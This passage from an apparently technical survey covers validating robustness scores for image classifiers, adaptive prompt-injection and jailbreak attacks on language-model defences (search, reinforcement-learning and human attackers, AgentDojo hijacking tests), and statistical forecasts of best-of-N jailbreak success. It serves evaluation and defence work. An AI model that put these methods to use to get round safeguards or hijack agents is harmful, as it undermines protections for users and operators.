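| Trans2 | 34.96% | 2 | 0.443 | 3 | 1 |
| LIBRARY | 29.22% | 3 | 0.449 | 2 | 1 |
| Fast | 26.24% | 4 | 0.273 | 5 | 1 |
| Trans3 | 25.32% | 5 | 0.275 | 4 | 1 |

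The squared rank differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24), or 0.8. The paper's text also gives 0.8, but its table caption gives 0.9, which is the correlation between GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images. The caption also gives 0.872 for the correlation between the two attack-based rankings. That figure should be 0.6, and 0.872 is impossible for five models without ties because the coefficient must then be a multiple of 0.1.

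The paper calls the match "almost perfect", but five models are too few to support that. They can be ranked in 120 ways, of which eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more and eight give −0.8 or less, so a result this extreme arises by chance 13 percent of the time.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. The paper compared an ℓ2 score with an ℓ∞ benchmark because RobustBench had no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet. It also used a softmax for ImageNet, although this type of conversion gave −0.50 on CIFAR-10 even after tuning. The results therefore don't show which conversion to trust on a new dataset.

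### When a margin tracks distance

Scores based on a classifier's lead over the runner-up rely on the assumption that images with a larger lead are farther from the nearest error. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption image by image in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call a model margin-consistent if its raw-score leads rank images in the same order as their true distances to the nearest error do. They prove that a single cut-off on the lead can separate robust from vulnerable images at every limit ε only if the model is margin-consistent.

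The distance estimates came from FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. For most robustly trained CIFAR models, the leads tracked the distances well, with rank correlations of up to 0.86. For two models, however, the lead was a poor guide to which images an attack could break.

This supports using the lead to pick out fragile images within one model, once an attack on a sample of images has confirmed the relationship. It doesn't justify using the lead to compare models. Two models could both be perfectly margin-consistent while a lead of 5 corresponds to a distance of 0.3 in one and 0.6 in the other.

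### RDI: how tightly a model groups its images

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, look at how a model arranges images internally. Each image becomes a list of features, and the images assigned to one class form a cluster. Let A be the average distance from an image to the centre of its cluster, and let B be the average distance from the cluster centres to their common centre. Then

RDI = (B − A) / max(A, B).

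If B = 10 and A = 6, the score is 0.4. Tight, well-separated clusters score higher, on the theory that their members lie farther from a decision boundary.

Song and colleagues compared RDI with attacks on five image datasets, with six or seven models each, and on five speech models. RDI ranked the models in the same order as the attacks every time. Chance cannot explain that, but the attacks were a weak reference. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.1 of a pixel's range, but the PGD attack took ten steps of 0.0025, so its steps could move a pixel by at most 0.025 in total, a quarter of the limit. In Weng and colleagues' tests, fooling an undefended CIFAR-10 network took an average ℓ∞ change of about 0.018. A thorough attack with a limit of 0.1 would probably succeed on nearly every image for all six models, leaving almost no differences to predict. RDI may have predicted how quickly a short attack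 makes progress.

Accuracy on unaltered images is a useful baseline. On CIFAR-100, it ranks the six models in the same order as the attacks do. On Tiny-ImageNet, its ranking of seven models differs only by one swapped neighbouring pair, so RDI adds little on these two datasets. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, accuracy does not match the attack results, so RDI must contain information that accuracy does not.

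Most of these models had no defence. Song and colleagues also computed RDI for adversarially trained models, which learn from attacked images, and found that it nearly always rose. They did not report attack results for these models, so the rise matches expectations but is not confirmed by measured attack success.

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a more relevant test, on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. RDI and AutoAttack had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means they ranked at least about 90 percent of model pairs in the same order. This is encouraging, but it comes from one independent researcher whose own software uses RDI for screening. Talluri also wrongly criticises the original study for testing only convolutional networks, when its Tiny-ImageNet models include a vision transformer.

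### Fisher information

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how sharply a model's predicted probabilities can change around an image. For a small alteration δ, the change is approximately ½ δᵀF(x)δ, where F(x) is a matrix built from the model's gradients. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) gives the model's sensitivity in the most damaging direction. The score R_norm averages this eigenvalue over images, so lower is better, while R_spec averages its reciprocal, so higher is better.

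The main comparison covers four CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | R_norm | R_spec | Carlini–Wagner ASR | PGD ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

R_spec orders the four models exactly as the Carlini–Wagner attack does, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24. Its rank correlation with PGD is 0.8. R_norm has a rank correlation of 0.8 with Carlini–Wagner and 0.4 with PGD. Two scores and two attacks give four comparisons, so one perfect match in the ordering of four models is weak evidence.

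Zhang and colleagues discount the PGD results because the models had trained against a different attack, but that makes PGD the more useful test for validation. In another of their experiments, training a ResNet18 against Carlini–Wagner cut that attack's success rate by 68 percent and R_norm by a similar 66 percent. PGD's success rate fell by only 13 percent, to 86.67 percent. The score reflected the improvement against Carlini–Wagner but did not reflect how little the training helped against PGD.

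The two versions can contradict each other. Of three datasets, R_norm rates a ResNet18 as most vulnerable on medical images, while R_spec rates it as least vulnerable on them. An average of reciprocals can depend on a few images with eigenvalues close to zero. This probably explains VGG16's very large R_spec. High confidence alone can make eigenvalues this small. Multiplying a model's raw scores by five changes none of its answers, but it shrinks the eigenvalue roughly a hundredfold for an image whose top score leads by 2.

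Computing R_norm on the ResNet18 in the timing test took 267 seconds, longer than running the PGD attack (83 seconds) or the Carlini–Wagner attack (96 seconds). Zhang and colleagues present the score as a way to diagnose why a model is vulnerable, and they cite the computation required as one reason for not testing it on the RobustBench models.

### Validating a score on unseen models and attacks

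A fair test has to use models and attacks that played no part in designing or tuning the score.

1. **Fix the score.** Write down the full formula, including any temperature, the conversion to confidence values, the images and the treatment of rounding steps. State the threat model and whether the score predicts an order or a distance.
2. **Try harmless changes.** Multiply the raw scores by ten, then separately add a fine rounding step to the input. Neither should make a model look much more robust. CLEVER and RDI pass the first check because the constant cancels out, while GREAT Score and the Fisher scores can fail it. CLEVER fails the second unless the user corrects for the rounding.
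3. **Hold out whole families.** Group models by training method and research team, and set some groups aside. Include undefended models and at least one with known gradient masking. Do all the tuning on the remaining groups.
4. **Attack the held-out models.** Use at least one attack that the tuning did not use, under the norm named in the threat model, and check that it works properly. Repeat the attack on a second set of images to see how well two attack-based rankings agree with each other.
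5. **Check claimed bounds image by image.** A single successful alteration smaller than the score refutes a claimed lower bound. For an estimate, report how often and by how much the score exceeds the attack distance.
6. **Compare orders against cheap alternatives.** Calculate the rank correlation on the held-out models, and again among the most robust of them. Do the same for ordinary accuracy and for a short attack that takes as long as the score. A score that beats neither isn't worth using for ranking.
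7. **Report every version tried.** Include the conversions and settings that gave poor results.

The test estimates the correlation imprecisely when there are few held-out models. With ten independent models, an observed correlation of 0.90 is compatible with true values from about 0.5 to 0.98. With forty, the range narrows to about 0.8 to 0.95.

Testers with fewer models can hold out one family at a time, tune on the rest, and count how many pairs involving a held-out model are ranked correctly. They should compare scores only within the same round, because each round may use a different temperature.

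## Repeating the test with attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published defences for image classifiers held up against existing attacks but failed once someone designed an attack for them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference whose developers claimed robustness to attackers with full access. They found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for its attacker. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, which uses attacks designed for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, selected 13 recent defences and cut the accuracy of all 13 substantially below the published figures.

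A common mistake in the original tests was reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Adversarial training withstood the attacks in the 2018 study, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as one of the few defences that withstand adaptive tests, though it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

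### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models mostly went back to static attacks, or ran general-purpose attacks on small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked each with methods adapted to it. All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the defended system's response, selects the most promising attempts, and updates its approach before proposing the next input. Four families of attacker carry out this loop:

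- Gradient-based attackers use the model's internal values to choose words. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable for text and tried them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning attackers are language models that learn from a reward for progress towards the goal. Each had 32 sessions of five attempts per sample.
- Search attackers use one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to rate the results from 1 to 10. They had up to 800 queries per scenario.
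- Human attackers took part in an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

An automated attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time or more against 10 of the 12 defences. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. The two exceptions were the filter PIGuard, at 71 percent, and Data Sentinel, for which Nasr and colleagues measured how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The model did so with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

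An attacker that learns from a score can learn to exploit the score's faults. In one experiment, the reinforcement learning attacker found inputs that earned high scores but gave little information about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Seven of the defences were tested against the search attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The table gives the results for two of the four models tested. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching change how the prompt presents untrusted text, MELON compares two runs of the agent, and the other four are filters.

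| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
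| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a perfect score against this attack on that model would not show that the defence works.

The headline figure of 90 percent also depends on the model. The search reached 90 percent in 14 of the 28 combinations of seven defences and four models, none of them with GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the two prompt-based defences add nothing to the robustness of the undefended model. That fits the results for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the attack success rate fell from 75 to 47 percent with Spotlighting. Some of this drop may be chance, because each scenario was searched only once and results vary a lot between runs.

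The two attack columns for Gemini also differ in the number of tries. The static figure comes from a fixed attack, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 queries works. Part of the gap may therefore come from repetition rather than adaptation. Repeating the static attack 800 times would have shown how much of the gap comes from repetition.

### Why these rates do not rank the defences

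Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to compare defences. They tested each defence as its original paper did, so the goals and success criteria differ. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, while on AgentDojo it had to make an agent carry out a harmful action. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. The figures therefore do not show that PIGuard, which failed in 71 percent of cases, is safer than StruQ, which failed in all of them.

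The AgentDojo table removes some of these differences, but the ranking of the seven defences still depends on the model. Spotlighting has the highest attack success rate on Gemini and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard has a lower rate on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent. None of this weakens the main conclusion, because a single effective attack is enough to show that a near-zero score was too optimistic.

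The human contest has similar limits. Participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search attack, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them. But this compares hundreds of people with one automated run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

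Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. The contest gave more points for shorter attacks, so people who had succeeded had a reason to keep submitting variants, and different people may have worked on the two versions.

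### How much success rises when attacks adapt

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences for agents, using the highest success rate of each type of attack against each defence. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average across defences was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

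| Defence, on Qwen3-4B | Highest static rate | Highest adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The two columns cover different sets of cases. The static rates come from 420 cases. To save computing time, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because a static attack had already worked on them against the undefended model. Even static attacks would probably have succeeded more often on these cases. The undefended model's rate also rose, by 11.3 points, but that rise combines the effects of easier cases and better attacks. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would have separated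 the two effects with little extra computing time.

Case selection is unlikely to explain all of the rise in attack success against PIGuard from 5.7 to 50 percent. But with 40 cases, a rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 points, and taking the highest rate among six attacks favours those that did well by chance.

The rise from static to adaptive score is 2 points for Prompt Sandwiching and 44 for PIGuard, so adding a fixed number of points to a static score can't reliably predict the adaptive one. The ranking of the seven defences also changes. The rank correlation between static and adaptive scores is about 0.68, and PIGuard falls from second best to a tie for fourth.

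He and colleagues also propose their own defence, RETA, which trains an agent to check each action against the user's request. The best adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded against it in three of 40 cases (7.5 percent), which is compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 20 percent. All six attacks were automated, so a skilled person who studied RETA might do better.

### When generated attacks do worse

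Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tried to reduce the resources adaptive testing needs so that it could be used routinely. Their tool starts with known injections and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model uses the ranking to infer why some attempts failed and what kind of defence might be active, then writes one new injection. The tool tests it on the defended agent and updates the ranking, repeating this process for six rounds in total. The attacker sees only how often each injection succeeded.

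On agents running GPT-4o-mini, the generated attacks raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0 to 28.0 percent and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6 to 33.4 percent. But without any defence, they succeeded less often than the static attack, at 52.4 percent compared with 58.6 percent. The gap was wider on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 34.7 percent compared with 50.4 percent.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons why the adaptive attack, AutoDojo, can succeed less often than the static one. The static attack is a blunt command, which works well when nothing blocks it, while the generated attacks are subtler and less effective as plain instructions. AutoDojo also has to return a new injection, even if a known one worked better. They chose this rule to measure what the generation step adds by itself. A real attacker could use the older injection, so the success rate available to an attacker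 is at least the higher of the two figures. Against the defence ROPE on GPT-4o-mini, the static attack succeeded 6.4 percent of the time and AutoDojo 4.4 percent, so reporting only the adaptive result would make ROPE look safer than it is.

Giving the attacker more information also had an odd effect. When the tool also received feedback on why each injection had failed, including PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. The language model had started to write injections that got past the filter but that the agent no longer followed. A competent attacker can ignore extra information, so the success rate fell because the search was weaker, not because the defence had improved.

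Unlike the defences that failed, CaMeL kept the success rate of both attacks at or below 1.8 percent on all five models. It plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and checks where the data for each action came from. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on GPT-4o-mini from 66.7 to 26.3 percent. Nasr and colleagues had left out defences of this type because most of their scenarios would have been impossible to attack by design, so their results do not apply to such defences.

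### New attacks on unseen tasks

Attackers can also develop an attack on some tasks and reuse it on others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. The tests used AgentDojo and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks well. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in one simulated office environment, then tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

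The model is two years old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the test design is still useful. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* works on each scenario separately. CAISI measured an attack that works on tasks its designers had not used to develop it, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who plants the same text in thousands of inboxes.

CAISI also repeated its attacks without changing them. Across five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25. In about a fifth of the cases the attack failed all 25 times, so the average again hides wide differences between cases. The goals also varied in potential damage, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and CAISI recommends reporting each one separately.

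### How strong should the attacker be?

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and computing power a test should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes the attacker knows how the defence works. As in cryptography, they also give the attacker ample resources, because they want to find out whether a defence works rather than how hard it is to break. They accept a defence that relies on attacks needing too much computing power only if current technology can't supply that much, which rules out a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors.

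Ma and colleagues limit their claim to an attacker they consider realistic, who can post text that an agent might read and pay for access to a leading language model, but knows neither the user's request nor which defence is running. They say the results of Nasr and colleagues show what is breakable "in principle", and object that an attack involving human experts is hard to reproduce or repeat at scale. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly examined whether image defences that had failed against attackers with full access might still stop weaker ones. It related the performance of nine defences to the strength of an adaptive attacker without such access.

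Testing with a capable attacker who has every advantage is more informative because, if that attacker fails, weaker ones will probably fail too. A weak attacker's failure doesn't show whether a strong one would fail. Secrecy is also easily lost. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence and 95 percent when the attacker knew it fully. A user who relied on the lower figure would lose some protection as soon as the design leaked.

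Where the search succeeded, it needed few queries, with a median of between 13 and 110 to reach the first success, depending on the defence and model. But it had unusually good feedback. When attacking filters, for example, it had access to the filter's confidence score, which an outsider sending emails to a company's agent would not see. An outsider might need far more attempts, and failed ones could raise an alarm.

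A company choosing a defence, however, needs to know more than that every candidate can be broken. Cryptographers can demand security against very powerful attackers because they have schemes that appear to provide it. The closest equivalents for language model agents restrict what the agent can do and may prevent it from finishing much of its work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

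A limited claim about a defence is legitimate if its limits are clear before the test. Athalye and colleagues followed this principle by testing each defence against the attacker specified in its own claims. But an attacker defined as "someone who can pay for a leading language model" gets stronger every year, so a claim about expected attackers needs a date and a list of the tools they had. A developer who says that a defence *prevents* prompt injection has set no such limits, and should expect it to be tested against the strongest attackers available.

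### Choosing budgets and equalising effort

Testers can satisfy both sides by measuring attack success at several levels of attacker effort. The procedure below is for comparing two or more defended systems.

1. State what the attacker knows about each defence and what feedback follows each attempt. If the claim covers only outsiders, repeat part of the test with attackers who know the design, to find out how much the result depends on secrecy.
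2. Draw the cases at random and use the same ones throughout. Run static and adaptive attacks on all of them, with and without the defence. Repeat the static attacks as many times as the adaptive attacker may try. Develop reusable attacks on separate cases.
3. Set limits on queries, spending on the attacker's models and hours of skilled work. Include the effort that went into developing the attack.
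4. Give each system the same number of hours from equally skilled people who have read its documentation, and let them adapt the attacks to it. Then give each system the same number of automated runs.
5. Count a case as broken if any attack, static or adaptive, succeeds within the limits, and record how much effort the first success took.
6. Publish the success rate at each level of effort, along with the share of user tasks completed. List separately any runs in which the attacker never received a useful signal.

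For a claim about expected attackers, the largest budget should depend on what an attack could earn. Someone who could gain $500 by redirecting one payment would not spend $5,000 on a single inbox, but might if the same attack worked on a thousand. For a claim about the strongest attacker, testers should keep doubling the budget until the attack success rate stops rising, then try fresh starts and different methods. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but they expect several independent runs would have found more. With AutoDojo, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0 percent after two rounds to 28.0 after six and 30.8 after twelve.

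Running the same code against every system does not guarantee equal effort, because the code may suit one system better than the others. Comparisons of attacks can also be misleading when every attack has the same budget. Ma and colleagues first gave rival attacks the same number of queries as their own tool, AutoDojo. This was fewer than the rivals' developers had used. With their published budgets, two rivals that use reinforcement learning improved against nearly every defence, one of them substantially, although AutoDojo still did best against eight defences.

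Automated searches also need repeating. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested whether a language model that grades answers is harder to manipulate when the answer arrives as the output of a tool. They ran the same search against each of five prompt layouts, with six random starts for each of three attacking models, or 18 runs per layout. Each run had seven rounds to find an attack using 20 questions, and they then tested its best attack on 60 new questions.

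The results varied widely between runs. When GPT-5.4 graded mathematics answers under one ordinary layout, the average success rate was 43 percent, with a standard deviation of 42 points across runs. A single run could therefore have produced almost any success rate, and even the average of 18 runs has a standard error of about 10 points. Presenting the answer as tool output raised the average by 17 points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 38. Gros and Gleave could reach a firmer conclusion only by looking across several models, most of which became easier to manipulate on this task. The average also describes an attacker who runs only one search. An attacker who can run 18 would keep the best result, so testers should report both the average and the best result.

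A median number of queries is a poor summary of effort if it leaves out the failures. For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to the first success. But the search failed on 53 percent of the scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800. Reporting the success rate at each level of effort avoids this problem, as in these invented results for two systems with 200 goals each.

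| Queries allowed per goal | Goals reached, system P | Goals reached, system Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 9% | 2% |
| 100 | 18% | 21% |
| 400 | 20% | 46% |
| 800 | 20% | 58% |

Testers would prefer system Q if they stopped at ten queries but P if they allowed 400. If Q's vendor had predicted a rate of 20 percent, the prediction would be about right for an attacker with 100 queries and far too low for one with 800. Q's rate is still rising at the end of the test, so 58 percent is a lower bound on what a more persistent attacker could achieve. P's rate has levelled off, which could mean that the remaining 160 goals can't be achieved or that this search method can't find attacks that would achieve them. Testers would have to try a different kind of attacker on those goals to find out which.

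## Predicting success at attempt counts too large to test

In the last example, attacks on System Q were still succeeding on new goals when testers stopped at 800 queries per goal. A laboratory can run hundreds of tries per goal, sometimes thousands, while a deployed system may face millions. To estimate attack success at counts too large to test, testers fit a curve to the results they have and extend it.

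### The power law in best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking repeats a harmful request with random superficial changes, such as odd capitalisation, until one version works. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tried up to 10,000 versions of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, complied with 0.6 percent of the requests when asked once without changes. The attack succeeded on 41 percent of the requests within 100 versions and on 78 percent within 10,000.

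For most models the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

where N is the number of versions tried, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. Under this law, every tenfold increase in N shrinks −log(ASR) by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 0.89 at 100 versions to 0.25 at 10,000, a factor of about 0.53 per tenfold increase. If that continued, 100,000 versions would succeed on about 88 percent of the requests.

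Hughes and colleagues checked the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 versions and predicting the attack success rate at 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, or 4.6 overall. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final rates.

Some of the measured curves were also wrong at high attempt counts. The attack on a request stopped when the judge flagged a success, and people then reviewed the flagged responses. If a reviewer overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure, although further attempts might have succeeded. This flattened the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, making attack success appear to have reached a limit.

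### Why the average rises so slowly

A power law is surprising because, if each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all K tries fail is (1 − p)^K, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that failure rates on individual requests do fall exponentially, and traced the slower decline of the average to differences between requests.

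Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of goals with success probabilities of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent per try. About 30 tries are enough to achieve nearly all of the easiest group, but the next group takes about 300 and the one after that about 3,000. The success rate within each group rises quickly over a limited range of tries, but the average across groups rises slowly because those ranges are so far apart. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of goals with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, as its success rate rose faster than any power law. The attack had achieved every goal within the budget, so no very hard goals remained to slow the average's rise.

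The forecast therefore depends mostly on the goals that testers know least about, those with few successes or none. Fitting a line to the average success rates works badly for these goals. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out that the rates at different attempt counts K are calculated from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are much noisier than others. In their comparison, regression often predicted success rates above 100 percent. The 2024 formula from Hughes and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it can never exceed 100 percent. The regression formula that Kazdan and colleagues print is cruder.

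### Fitting a beta distribution

An alternative is to model how p varies between goals and calculate the average from that. The usual choice is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

Here α and β are just the two parameters of the distribution, and α no longer stands for the attack success probability. A small α puts many goals close to zero. If tries are independent, the expected share of goals still unreached after K tries is

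F(K) = Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+K) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+K)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The expected best-of-K rate is 1 − F(K). For large K, F(K) is close to a constant times K^(−α), so the beta distribution also leads to a power law.

With α = 0.2 and β = 19.8, the average p is α/(α+β), or 1 percent. The table compares the resulting rates with the rates if every goal had a p of exactly 1 percent.

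| Tries per goal | Best-of-K rate, beta distribution | Best-of-K rate, every goal average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 30.5% | 63.4% |
| 10,000 | 71.3% | 100.0% |

Assuming that every goal has the average success probability per attempt doubles the predicted success rate at 100 attempts, compared with the beta distribution. At 10,000 attempts, this assumption leaves no goals unachieved, while the beta distribution leaves 29 percent. The gap arises because attacks tend to achieve the easier goals first, so the remaining goals are increasingly the hard ones. After j failures, the expected success probability per attempt, p, for a remaining goal is α/(α+β+j), which falls from 1 percent at the start to 0.17 percent after 100 failures and 0.002 percent after 10,000.

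Testers can also make the opposite mistake by using each goal's observed success rate as its p. A goal with no successes in 100 tries then has p = 0 no matter how many more attempts are forecast, which makes the forecast too low.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid both mistakes by choosing the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most likely. Their preferred forecast starts from the rate measured at n tries and uses only α to extend it to N:

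ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) · (n/N)^α.

In the example, a measured rate of 30.5 percent at 100 tries gives a forecast of 72.3 percent at 10,000 tries, close to the exact value of 71.3 percent.

### How accurate the beta forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They ran each of the 12 combinations 10,000 times per request, fitted the distribution to 100 of those tries and predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a forecast based on observed success rates.

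Eight of the 12 true attack success rates were above 90 percent, and at rates that high an error in percentage points looks small. In one case the method predicted that attacks would still fail on 3.6 percent of the requests after 1,000 tries, but they failed on only 1.3 percent. The method underestimated the success rate in nine of the 12 cases, which made the models look safer than they were. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine cases. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits partly to too many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded.

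The fitted distributions also explain why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted averages imply one-shot success rates of about 27 percent for the ADV-LLM attack and 15 percent for random text changes, under one of the judges. The random changes overtook ADV-LLM at 15 tries, and by 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM had the smaller α (0.16 against 0.37), so p was near zero for more of its requests.

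Testers with a fixed budget usually do better to add goals than to add tries per goal. In a simulation with 10,000 total tries, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 goals. Kazdan and colleagues instead always give the next try to the goal with the fewest successes so far, since another try at an easy goal reveals little about success at large K. They compared their forecasts with 10,000 real samples per problem. Across jailbreaks, mathematics and programming tasks, fitting a beta distribution to tries allocated this way came closest to the measured rates, at up to 1,000 tries.

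### A power law that steepens

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In this model the logarithm of p, rather than p itself, varies between prompts roughly along a bell curve. The best-of-K rate is then approximately

1 − average of exp(−K · p), with log p normally distributed.

This distribution has fewer prompts with a success probability extremely close to zero than a beta distribution does, so the share of prompts with no success after K tries falls more steeply as K grows. On a small Qwen model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. This steeper fall could also explain why the beta forecasts of Feng and colleagues tended to be too low.

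Using two Qwen models, Biroli fitted the new model to 100 random variants of each of 400 harmful prompts and checked it with 10,000 variants. Its predicted share of surviving prompts was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while a beta fit was off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and almost 2 on the other. With stricter judges, the new model did as well or better, and a simple power law was off by a factor of up to 20.

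These results support the shape of the curve, but they don't show that the method saves effort, because the fit used 30,000 responses per prompt (300 for each of the 100 variants), three times as many as the check used. Most of the variants were made by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user cannot do.

In Biroli's data, once only the hardest prompt in a benchmark remains, the surviving share falls exponentially because the curve follows that single prompt. This happens later in benchmarks with more prompts. If the success rate suddenly rises faster near the end of a test, the reason may therefore be only that the benchmark has run out of hard prompts.

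### The worst of many different requests

The forecasts so far concern repeated tries at the same goals. A developer may also want to know how a model will handle a large number of *different* requests, most of which it has never seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test request produces a harmful output, then convert it to a score,

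ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = c · ψ + d.

The logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ is modelled as cψ + d, with c and d fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψₙ = −(log n + d)/c, the score that about one request in n should exceed. The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

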